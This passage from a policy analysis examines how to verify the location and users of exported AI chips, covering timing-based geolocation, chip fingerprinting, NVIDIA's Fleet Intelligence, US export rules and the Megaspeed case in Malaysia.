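Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary remote location check has worked on NVIDIA's H100 chips, and Transformer, which quotes Grunewald, mentions a successful demonstration. Neither account gives the number of chips, the positions of the landmarks or the size of the errors. The prototype is therefore evidence that an H100 can answer a timed challenge, but not that a working network could reliably distinguish a chip in Johor from one in Guangzhou.

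Other organisations have tried parts of the method. Census Labs tested attestation on H100s in Google's cloud and found that the core steps worked as expected. This supports step 4 of the check but is not evidence about distance. Two people told Reuters that Alphabet uses a similar method to locate its own AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Alphabet has a much easier task than an export agency because it controls the chips, the buildings and the network.

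Alpay and Alpay published more detail about the accuracy of timing. In their first test, a rented machine in Sofia sent signals to 48 landmarks, 30 of which gave usable results. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. The test excluded nine of the ten false locations listed in the paper but accepted Reykjavik. (The text gives the number of false locations as 11, apparently counting the true one.)

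They then reversed the direction, so that measuring devices around the world sent signals to the rented machine. The devices belonged to RIPE Atlas, a public measurement network whose landmarks have known positions. This worked much better:

| | B200 | V100 |
|---|---|---|
| Responding devices | 169 | 167 |
| Distance from the claimed site | Within 44 km | Within 270 km |
| Circle around the nearest usable device | 79 km | 298 km |
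| False locations excluded | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

The 79 km figure follows from the formula, since the nearest device got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds. The V100 result was looser because the nearest landmark was farther away. Either result would still easily distinguish a chip in Johor from one in Guangzhou.

These tests covered one machine of each type, and Alpay and Alpay compared the results with the location that the provider claimed. Nobody visited the buildings, and the providers had no apparent reason to lie. The timed replies came from the server's network connection and carried no signature from the chip. To tie the location to a particular chip, Alpay and Alpay separately measured tiny differences in how quickly the parts of the chip reach its memory. These differences were enough to tell two chips apart, but the chips were different models, which are much easier to distinguish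 than two chips of the same model.

The approach suits a mission without enforcement powers because Alpay and Alpay needed no more cooperation from NVIDIA or the data centre than any paying customer gets. A mission could rent chips from a Malaysian cloud company, time them and publish the results. Because RIPE Atlas measurements are public, a sceptical government could repeat the calculation. However, the mission would learn only about the machines the company chose to rent to it.

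### Telling one H200 from another

Tee and Happel worked on the harder problem of distinguishing chips of the same model, and wanted a method that did not depend on a chip's stored key. Their program makes the processing units on a chip race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they succeed. Small manufacturing differences affect which units tend to succeed first, so the order serves as a fingerprint. The verifier sends a seed, a number that changes which units take part and how long they wait, so each seed produces a different fingerprint from the same chip.

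The researchers rented 24 H200 chips and ran the program on each chip ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. For each chip and seed, they used eight runs as the registered fingerprint and tried to match the other two. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). When they ran the program twice and took the better match, they identified the right chip every time (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%).

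The experiment tested whether chips could be identified and did not measure their locations. Picking one chip out of 24 is also much easier than picking one out of the hundreds of thousands a national register might list. Tee and Happel say the method needs tests on more chips, over a chip's whole life, at different temperatures and after transport. They would also have to show that nobody could produce the fingerprint without the chip.

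Variation in running time is a less obvious difficulty. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, but the location check depends on differences of a few milliseconds. If the running time varied by 1%, or 29 milliseconds, the uncertainty in distance would be 2,900 km at fibre speed, more than the distance from Johor to Guangzhou. A variation of 0.1% would reduce the uncertainty to an acceptable 290 km. Tee and Happel recognise that the running time must be consistent, but report only its approximate length.

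The fingerprint must also be recorded before the check begins. Tee and Happel propose recording it before sale, but this would not cover chips already in use. A verifier might register those during a visit, when she can see where they are.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA's own system is the closest to actual use. In December 2025, TRT World reported that the company had privately demonstrated software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays with NVIDIA-run servers. NVIDIA presented it as an optional service to help data-centre operators keep their chips running well, and later released it as Fleet Intelligence.

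An operator installs a small program on its servers that collects information such as power use, temperature and faults, which NVIDIA displays on an online dashboard. The dashboard can group machines into zones, but the operator creates each zone by enrolling machines under the same physical or cloud location. A zone called "Johor" is therefore only the operator's claim about where the machines are, and the verifier still needs the timing to test it.

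To verify a chip's identity, the agent gathers evidence and signs it with certificates on the chip. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026) describes a similar location check, in which the software records operating data, including network delay, signs the data and sends it to NVIDIA's verification server. NVIDIA and BIS can then compare the result with the site on the export licence.

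If that account is right, it matters who measures the delay. The verifier controls the measurement when a landmark times a signed reply. If software on the customer's server measures the delay instead and the chip signs the result, the signature shows which chip was involved but not whether the measurement was correct. NVIDIA may combine the two methods, but it has published no figures on location accuracy, and no independent test of the location function is public.

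The checks also don't cover every chip. According to daily.dev's *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence for Real-Time GPU Fleet Visibility and Optimization*, identity checks work on NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. TRT World reported only that NVIDIA was exploring support for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Those two chips are involved in a large part of the known smuggling cases.

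On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive testified to the Senate Banking Committee, NVIDIA said it would require some overseas customers to use Fleet Intelligence. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the requirement applies to some foreign cloud providers that specialise in AI computing and will support Commerce Department audits, but CafeF says it covers all such providers outside the United States. NVIDIA also promised to check customers' sites after delivery.

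CBS News reported that the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips. NVIDIA told Tom's Hardware that tens of millions of its processors were in service in approved countries. Coverage was therefore probably around 1% or less, although NVIDIA's figure may include processors of little interest to export officials. The new requirement should raise that share, but it apparently does not apply to ordinary companies, universities and governments that own their chips.

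### Chips that do not answer

A chip in a box cannot reply to a landmark, so the check misses diversion during shipping and storage. It does not cover stock such as the boxes that Megaspeed reportedly would not let NVIDIA open.

The number of silent chips could be large even if nobody were smuggling. If exporters sent 10,000 chips a month to Malaysia, and each chip spent three months in transit and storage, about 30,000 chips would be silent at any time. A verifier could ask for an explanation when a chip has not answered within, say, six months of shipment, but a smuggler would then have six months to move the chip.

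A chip's failure to respond is easier to interpret if it has responded before. If all 2,000 chips in a hall stop responding on the same night, the likely cause is a power cut or a network fault. If 500 stop while the rest continue, the operator may have sold them, moved them to another hall or taken them out for repair. The pattern helps the verifier decide where to ask questions and where to send one of her few inspectors, but she cannot determine from it which explanation is true.

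Some data centres keep their computers off the internet for security. CAIS Action Fund, an American advocacy group that supports mandatory location checks, suggests periodic on-site audits for these sites. Audits bring back the problem of access that remote checks were meant to avoid, at military and government sites that are among the least likely to admit a foreign inspector.

### Cost

The 2024 report estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald cite the same report for a much higher total: under $1 million to develop the firmware, and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks.

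The estimates may differ because of the size of the network. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. With 500 landmarks, the higher estimate is $5,000 to $25,000 per landmark per year. A small network around a few risky countries would cost far less, and its operators could rent existing servers.

Even the highest figure, $12.5 million a year, would be only $12.50 per chip if the network tracked a million chips, and an H100 costs around $30,000. If an inspection cost $10,000 (a number chosen for illustration), the same money would pay for 1,250 inspections, slightly fewer than the end-use checks BIS makes each year across all controlled products.

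The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the two methods in more detail. It found timed signals more cost-effective than physical inspections, but concluded that the best system would probably add a small number of inspections. Infobae dates this finding to September 2026. The conclusion makes sense because an automated system is needed to check thousands of chips every day, but it can't look inside a box as a visitor can.

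### The Chip Security Act

Some members of Congress want to make location checks a condition of export. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version six days later. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former particle physicist, co-sponsored the House version. He had told Reuters that the technology was readily available and that NVIDIA's chips already contained much of it. Independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed.

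The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. An amendment filed that June with the House Rules Committee (2026) would have the government assess possible mechanisms, their cost and their technical feasibility.

The bill does not require timed signals, although it is known as a chip-tracking law. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the draft: inspections of facilities, formal statements by companies and location signals from the chips. A law that accepted a company's statement would add little to existing end-use declarations. The bill's effect would depend largely on what the Commerce Department required in practice.

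The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they had put nothing in writing. NVIDIA did not confirm this, and Foster has an interest in showing that his bill is practical.

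NVIDIA's announcement of 30 November is better evidence of feasibility than Foster's recollection, because the company would be unlikely to require customers to use software that it thought could not work. The association was more justified in calling the technology untested, since the public evidence on accuracy still consists of a few small experiments.

Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. Eastland reported for Bloomberg that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill. Both chambers still had to pass that package, as they have every year for more than half a century. This version would have the Commerce Department require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for tracking their location or monitoring inventory.

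*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, found that the draft bill it examined left open important questions about how to verify a location if the chip's protected area had been compromised and what would happen to users who sent false data. The bill also would not let anyone disable a diverted chip, so somebody would still have to find it and persuade a government to act.

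### Back doors and consent

China's main objection is that a chip that reports its location may also do other things for the United States. In the summer of 2025, its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over the H20 chip. The regulator claimed that American experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely, according to *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). NVIDIA denies that its chips contain back doors (hidden means of access).

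Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that a location check would reveal nothing about what a customer was doing with a chip. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, which stops a chip from working in certain places.

The concern still has some basis. Fleet Intelligence collects much more than location, including how heavily an operator uses its chips, which could be commercially sensitive. Its agent is open source, so operators can at least inspect the code. Foster also plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. A foreign government that accepts location checks now could reasonably wonder whether remote control will come later.

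This objection matters most in countries whose cooperation the United States needs. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify where chips are, but argues that a government mandate would make it look as if the United States controls the technology. Buyers in India or the Gulf might then prefer chips from Huawei, even if the check were harmless.

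Data centre operators could also benefit from location checks. The 2024 report argues that reliable checks could reduce the need for export bans or licences covering whole countries. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes a BIS authorisation for foreign data centres that depended on the applicant's ability to verify that chips had not left the intended country. BIS named delay-based checks as one way to do this. A data centre in Johor might accept a timed signal every hour if it could then get its next servers without a long wait for a licence.

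An international mission could make the arrangement easier to accept by running the landmarks itself and collecting only signed replies and their times. It would not need to see how busy the chips were or send any data to Washington. But it would still need NVIDIA to confirm which certificate belongs to which serial number, and it would need the operator to let the messages through.

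## What data centres and host governments disclose about chips and their users

A timed signal can show that a chip is in Johor but not whether a company in Shanghai has rented it. To learn who uses the chips, a mission without enforcement powers depends mainly on declarations that data centres make to their suppliers or their government.

A declaration can help a verifier who does not trust the person making it. It commits that person to a claim she can compare with other records, and lying may itself be an offence. Singapore could charge people with deceiving server suppliers without first proving where the servers had gone. But operators seldom declare information unless they are required to. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), yet until late 2026 it did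 not ask operators who used their chips.

### The 12 million TPP threshold

The BIS rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The requirement applies whatever the buyer wants the chips for.

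A separate requirement applies everywhere outside the United States. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. A restricted company is one that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

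TPP, or total processing performance, combines a chip's peak speed with the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bits per number

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so the formula counts it as two operations. An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion of them per second with 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 757.96, so 758 H100s exceed the threshold. They would fill 95 eight-chip servers. National Law Review gives the equivalents for other chips:

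| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

This installation is small by industry standards. In May 2025 BIS had advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, but 95 H100 servers need only about 1 megawatt before cooling.

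The threshold appears to limit how much capacity restricted companies can use at once, but not their total computing. A Chinese company that rented 757 H100s for a year would stay below the threshold, yet could do about 345 times as much computing as one that exceeded it by renting 800 for a day.

Recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country licence if their suppliers send BIS a monthly report. According to National Law Review (2026), the report must list the parties and their parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The list does not include serial numbers, so an auditor could compare the reported quantity with the number of chips in a data hall but could not tell from the report whether they were the same chips.

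American companies get no such exemption from the limit on restricted customers. But the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported, so it does not stop a Chinese company from renting computing power there.

### Linked sites and indirect customers

BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. Holland & Knight describes linked data centers as separate sites connected physically or digitally so that they operate as a single pool. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Jakarta as one pool, it has access to about 12.7 million TPP, although each site provides only 6.3 million.

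An inspector in Johor would find nothing wrong with the 400 chips there. To detect a problem, she would need the rental contract or records from the software that assigns jobs to the two sites. Malaysia and Indonesia would each have only half the evidence unless they shared it.

The rule also requires chip sellers to find out how their data-centre customers screen the companies that rent the chips, and whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls those companies. This extends the ownership checks that sellers already make on their own buyers.

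If the data centre will not or cannot provide the information and the seller ships without resolving the doubt, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use. This gives honest operators a strong reason to answer, so refusals should be more informative than they used to be. But a dishonest operator can still send a customer list that names false owners, and the seller may have only company registers to check it against.

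Some customers covered by the rule would pass even a careful ownership check. Holland & Knight explains that the rule extends to a customer from an unrestricted country if it trains AI models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. For example, a Singaporean software firm might rent 800 H100s to train a model for a client in Shenzhen. The firm's shareholders may all be Singaporean, and the only evidence of the client may be a contract that the data centre has never seen.

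### Violations without movement

Suppose a data centre in Johor lawfully imports 1,000 H100s and rents them to a Japanese carmaker. The carmaker leaves, and a Chinese company rents 800 of them. The Chinese company now has access to 12.7 million TPP, although no chip has moved. According to WilmerHale, BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", so the data centre needs a licence. The same could happen if the carmaker stayed and a Chinese company bought it.

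A location check, including NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, would show nothing unusual in either case.

The duty to get a licence falls on anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, including an operator that had no part in importing it. A company that sells chips without a licence must warn the recipient that a later change of use may require one. The warning at least makes it harder for an operator to claim it didn't know about the requirement.

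Data centres that already served restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. (*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) says the 90 days apply instead to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales, but the law firms agree that they apply to the data centres.) The applications should give BIS its first systematic evidence about who rents these chips, though only from operators that apply.

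BIS also claims that a 2023 rule already covered some rentals. That rule requires a licence to export chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS now says this includes cases where such a company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. A site with 200 H100s has only 3.2 million TPP, well below the new threshold. But if a Chinese company rented 120 of them, BIS could say that the exporter had needed a licence. It advises companies that broke the 2023 rule to report themselves. An auditor testing such a case would need usage records going back years, which a small operator may not have kept.

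WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has the legal authority for all of this. BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. An operator that expects a court to overturn the rule has less reason to volunteer information under it. An international mission would also need its own agreed definition of a prohibited rental, since other countries might not accept the American one.

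### What Malaysia records and plans to record

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) began requiring a permit to export high-performance AI chips of US origin or send them through the country. The ministry's announcement, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), confirms the date. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) wrongly dates the requirement to July 2026, but The Jakarta Post's copy of the same report gives the correct year.

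The permit requirement rests on a "catch-all" clause in Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act 2010. A company must notify the authorities at least 30 days before it moves an item that is not on the official control list if it knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone will misuse the item. The Star's *Miti imposes permit requirement on US-origin AI chip exports* (2025) describes the measure as an effort to close regulatory gaps. The notice period gives officials a month to ask questions while the chips are still in Malaysia. However, a smuggler would not give notice, and a trader caught without a permit might argue that he had no grounds for suspicion, although MITI's announcement that all such exports need a permit weakens that defence.

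Importing AI chips into Malaysia requires no permit. This makes it hard for the ministry to do the most useful calculation:

chips that should be in Malaysia = imports − permitted exports − scrapped chips

For example, if companies imported 50,000 chips, exported 5,000 with permits and scrapped 500, then 44,500 should remain. If data centres declared only 41,000, 3,500 would be unaccounted for. The ministry can count the permits it issues, but it lacks a dependable figure for imports because customs codes do not reliably separate AI chips from other processors.

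A planned disclosure law could supply one. According to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), the minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November 2026 that companies applying to build data centres would have to name the operator and location and state how many GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of chip NVIDIA sells for AI) they were bringing into the country. Data centres would also have to disclose their electricity consumption. Malaysia's Digital Ministry expects to introduce a data-centre bill in Parliament in 2027, so the American deadline in February will probably pass before any such law exists.

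Johari later said that data centres would have to declare only GPUs subject to US export controls. This reduces their paperwork but makes the declarations harder to check. Suppose a building uses 20 megawatts and its declared chips account for 8. The remaining 12 could be powering ordinary servers, AI chips made in China or controlled chips that the operator has hidden. If the operator had to declare every AI chip, it would at least have to say which. Under the narrower rule, the scope of Malaysia's disclosures would also change whenever Washington revised its controls.

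The ministry knows even less about users. Johari acknowledged that it did not yet have details from operators about their customers in China. The government therefore could not have said in November 2026 how much computing power Chinese companies were renting in Malaysia. Johari said the ministry would collect customer information on an ongoing basis. It had not issued an official notice about the American rule because it was still asking Washington for clarification.

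### Megaspeed and Speedmatrix

Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company whose imports included about 50,000 unexplained chips, operates in Malaysia through a subsidiary, Speedmatrix, which rents space in other companies' data centres and brings its own servers. The Rakyat Post's *Nvidia Chip Controversy With Malaysian Links, But MITI Says No Probe Yet* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Megaspeed spent $4.8 billion on NVIDIA chips between June 2024 and February 2026. The chips reportedly went to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China.

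US authorities had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and NVIDIA put it on a "no sell" list in June 2025, according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*. If both sets of dates are right, Megaspeed kept buying NVIDIA chips for about eight months after it was put on the list, perhaps from resellers or under older orders.

On 10 November 2026 Johari said that Malaysia had not opened an investigation into Speedmatrix because nobody had given the ministry evidence that the company had broken Malaysian law. He said he would assess any credible evidence or formal request from a foreign authority. Two days later he added that if Speedmatrix had bought the chips for its own use in the data centres, he could not see which law would allow an investigation.

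This argument is stronger than it may seem because MITI does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Malaysian law does restrict the export of these chips and punish false customs declarations. Speedmatrix would therefore have broken Malaysian law by sending chips to China without a permit, but apparently not by keeping them in Johor and renting them to a company in Shanghai. A mission in Malaysia would have to specify whose rule it was verifying, since the Malaysian government might readily help it look for missing chips but see no reason to help it find Chinese customers.

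The government's position then shifted or became clearer. Reuters reported on 12 November that Johari had no plans to investigate, but Malaysiakini's *Miti* reported that he told journalists that day that Malaysia would look into whether Speedmatrix had breached its export restrictions. On 13 November the ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether anyone had re-exported the chips. Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* reported that the home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, then disclosed that police had been investigating the wider allegations of diversion since April 2025. The investigation also involved customs, the tax authority and the central bank, which could give it access to financial records that a foreign observer would not normally see.

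Saifuddin would not say whether the police had found evidence of diversion, and did not specify whether they were investigating either company. Later in November, Johari said verification of Speedmatrix was continuing. These statements can all be true, since police may investigate a trade without investigating a particular company. But an observer who relied on the 10 November statement would have wrongly concluded that Malaysia was doing nothing.

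Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that BIS, MITI and NVIDIA, among others, had carried out "multiple on-site inspections and reviews" over six months and found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*. MITI responded in November 2026 that it had never cleared either company and that its visits were part of its regular monitoring of data centres, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*.

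Both accounts of the visits may be accurate, since finding nothing wrong in one hall does not rule out diversion elsewhere. If MITI had published which sites it visited, how many chips it counted and what it compared them with, outsiders could have judged how much the visits supported Megaspeed's denial.

Megaspeed has since hired an American law firm to make a full inventory of its GPUs and check its compliance with export controls. The inventory could be good evidence if the firm matched every serial number to NVIDIA's sales records and let BIS choose chips for a second check. It would be much weaker if only Megaspeed and its lawyers saw the results, because the company is paying for the work.

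### Singapore and the United Arab Emirates

Singapore's evidence on Megaspeed starts with what companies declared when servers passed through the country. CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* reports that, according to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia without selling them locally. Police were examining whether the servers then went elsewhere, contrary to the declarations. As in the 2025 fraud case, Singapore needs Malaysia's help to find out.

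In February 2026 Singapore barred a former Megaspeed executive from re-entering the country for giving investigators inaccurate information about her role at the company. A penalty for lying makes answers more reliable, but a foreign mission could not impose one.

US licensing for the United Arab Emirates relies more on approving particular companies. Holland & Knight notes that chips going to the Emirates also need a licence, except in transactions that involve only preapproved entities. The US exemption for the five other countries depends on where the recipient or its parent is headquartered. Preapproval could give BIS detailed information about a few large Emirati operators before the chips arrive, but that information would become outdated as the operators' customers changed. A mission in the Emirates could start with the approved companies and ask each for regular updates on its largest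 customers.

### From megawatts to chips

Electricity consumption is probably the most useful item in Malaysia's planned disclosures, because chips cannot run without power and the electricity company has its own meter. A verifier can use it to estimate how many chips a building could be running:

chips = power × share used by AI servers / (overhead × power per chip)

The overhead is the building's total power divided by the power that reaches its computers. An overhead of 1.3 means that cooling and other equipment use 0.3 watts for every watt that reaches the computers. The power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the server's fans, processors and memory.

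Bridge Data Centres told lenders in February 2026 that it had reassigned to another cloud provider 68.4 megawatts once earmarked for Megaspeed, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Business Times. This figure, from Megaspeed's plans in Malaysia, is a realistic quantity, but the assumptions below are illustrative.

| | Low count | Middle count | High count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share used by AI servers | 50% | 80% | 100% |
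| Overhead | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Power per chip | 2.0 kW | 1.4 kW | 1.0 kW |
| Estimated chips | 11,400 | 30,000 | 68,400 |

The highest estimate is six times the lowest, although every assumption is plausible. An overhead of 1.0 would be right if the 68.4 megawatts already excluded cooling, but data-centre companies do not always make clear whether their power figures do. Newer chips each use more power than the H100. A building may also hold ordinary servers, or not yet use its full electricity supply.

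More detailed disclosures would narrow the range. If the operator declared that all its chips were H100s, and a meter showed 68.4 megawatts going to AI servers alone, only the power per chip would remain uncertain. At 1.0 to 1.3 kilowatts each, the estimate would be 52,600 to 68,400 chips.

Power data are better for exposing implausible claims, such as 20,000 chips at an address with power for 8,000, than for counting chips. Recorded consumption is a stricter test than available supply because it can also expose operators who claim to be running chips they have sold.

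Electricity consumption is much less informative about who uses the chips. The 758 H100s that exceed the American threshold draw about 1 megawatt, or 1.4% of 68.4 megawatts, which ordinary changes in workload could easily hide. If a Chinese company took over chips that a Japanese one had been using, the building's consumption might not change.

### Auditing the capacity that customers buy

To learn about a data centre's customers, an auditor has to examine what it sells. She could begin by comparing its total capacity with its sales, both measured in chip-hours (one chip used for one hour). A data centre with 20,000 chips has a capacity of 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The auditor would add up the hours it billed to customers, used itself, or lost to repairs and idle time, and ask about any that were missing.

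This works better at small sites. A hidden customer using 758 chips all month would take up 38% of the capacity of a 2,000-chip data centre, which would be hard to explain as idle time. In a 20,000-chip data centre, the same customer would take up under 4%, which an operator could plausibly attribute to repairs and unsold hours.

At a large site, the auditor could concentrate on the biggest customers. If the site has 20,000 H100s, no more than 26 customers can each use 758 of them at the same time, so she could check every such customer. For each, she would compare the contract with the company's ownership, the source of its payments and its usage records.

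The obvious way to evade this check is to divide the order among several companies. Ten companies could each rent 80 chips and let the same Chinese developer use them. None would be among the largest customers, but together they would provide 12.7 million TPP. The auditor could look for accounts that share a payer or an administrator, or that start and stop their jobs together, but this would require much more intrusive records than a list of large customers.

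Anyone relying on an operator's logs would also have to consider whether the operator had altered them. They could compare the logs with invoices, bank receipts and electricity meter readings. If the logs show most of the chips idle on a night when the building drew nearly full power, either the logs are wrong or something else was using the electricity. US regulators could require such logs and audits for high-performance computers in the 1990s, but one building may now have hundreds of customers who never visit it.

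### Confidentiality in shared buildings

Many data centres are shared through colocation, in which a landlord provides the building, power and cooling, and tenants such as Speedmatrix bring their own servers. A tenant may then rent computing power to a cloud company with customers of its own. Information about one chip is therefore divided among several parties.

| Party | Probably knows | May not know |
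|---|---|---|
| Electricity company | The building's total consumption | Who the tenants are |
| Landlord | Each tenant's name, floor space and power use | What chips a tenant has and who rents them |
| Tenant | Its chips and direct customers | Whom those customers serve |
| Cloud customer | What it runs and for whom | Whether the chips arrived lawfully |

Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that the ministry's lack of customer data was understandable because Malaysia had not previously required operators to disclose it and most had confidentiality agreements with their clients. He added that colocation operators may know little about who ultimately uses the computing power.

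Tan recommends a secure, confidential reporting system that would let the authorities identify affected sites without exposing commercially sensitive information. Each operator could first tell the ministry only how much capacity it rented to companies from restricted countries and how it had checked who owned those companies. An independent auditor, bound to secrecy, would then examine the contracts at a sample of sites and report whether the totals were accurate. A mission could publish the auditor's conclusion without naming any customers.

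The two-stage system would need a clause in rental contracts, or a law, allowing operators to show their records to the auditor. Otherwise an honest operator could refuse because it had promised its customers secrecy. The American rule already pressures operators to renegotiate such promises, because a supplier that cannot get the information may be unable to ship the next servers.

### What a host gains or risks

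Malaysia has a large economic interest in keeping its access to American chips. Data centres accounted for 35.2% of the investment it approved between January and September 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion). BIS decides licence applications for the five countries case by case, considering how effective each country's export controls are and how well it coordinates with BIS on enforcement. A government that shares reliable data could therefore improve its companies' chances of getting chips.

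The United States has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the Commerce Department will look for these countries and may respond with measures such as import restrictions and Entity List designations. Import restrictions could affect industries that have nothing to do with AI, so even ministries outside the technology sector have a reason to care about data centres.

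Operators and host governments also take risks by cooperating. Chinese companies are important customers for some of these data centres and might go elsewhere if operators reported them to Washington. A host that helps either the United States or China may face retaliation from the other. China's foreign ministry called the American rule economic coercion and said that Beijing would take "necessary measures" to protect its interests.

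Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, says it works closely with the American and Singaporean authorities but will check independently under Malaysian law. The police report their findings to MITI, which is responsible for passing them to the United States. This arrangement protects Malaysia's sovereignty and gives any evidence a clear legal basis, but the United States receives only what MITI chooses to send. A mission that wanted to judge the findings for itself would have to ask for the underlying records.

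The American threat could even make those records less reliable. If host officials expect the United States to punish their country whenever someone discovers diversion, they have a reason not to look hard for it. The rule refers to countries that tolerate evasion, which suggests that the United States would punish only those that ignore diversion. That would give officials a reason to investigate and report it, but a foreign minister might not rely on the distinction. The Commerce Department could make it more credible by promising in advance that cases a host discovers and reports itself would not count against that country's licence applications.
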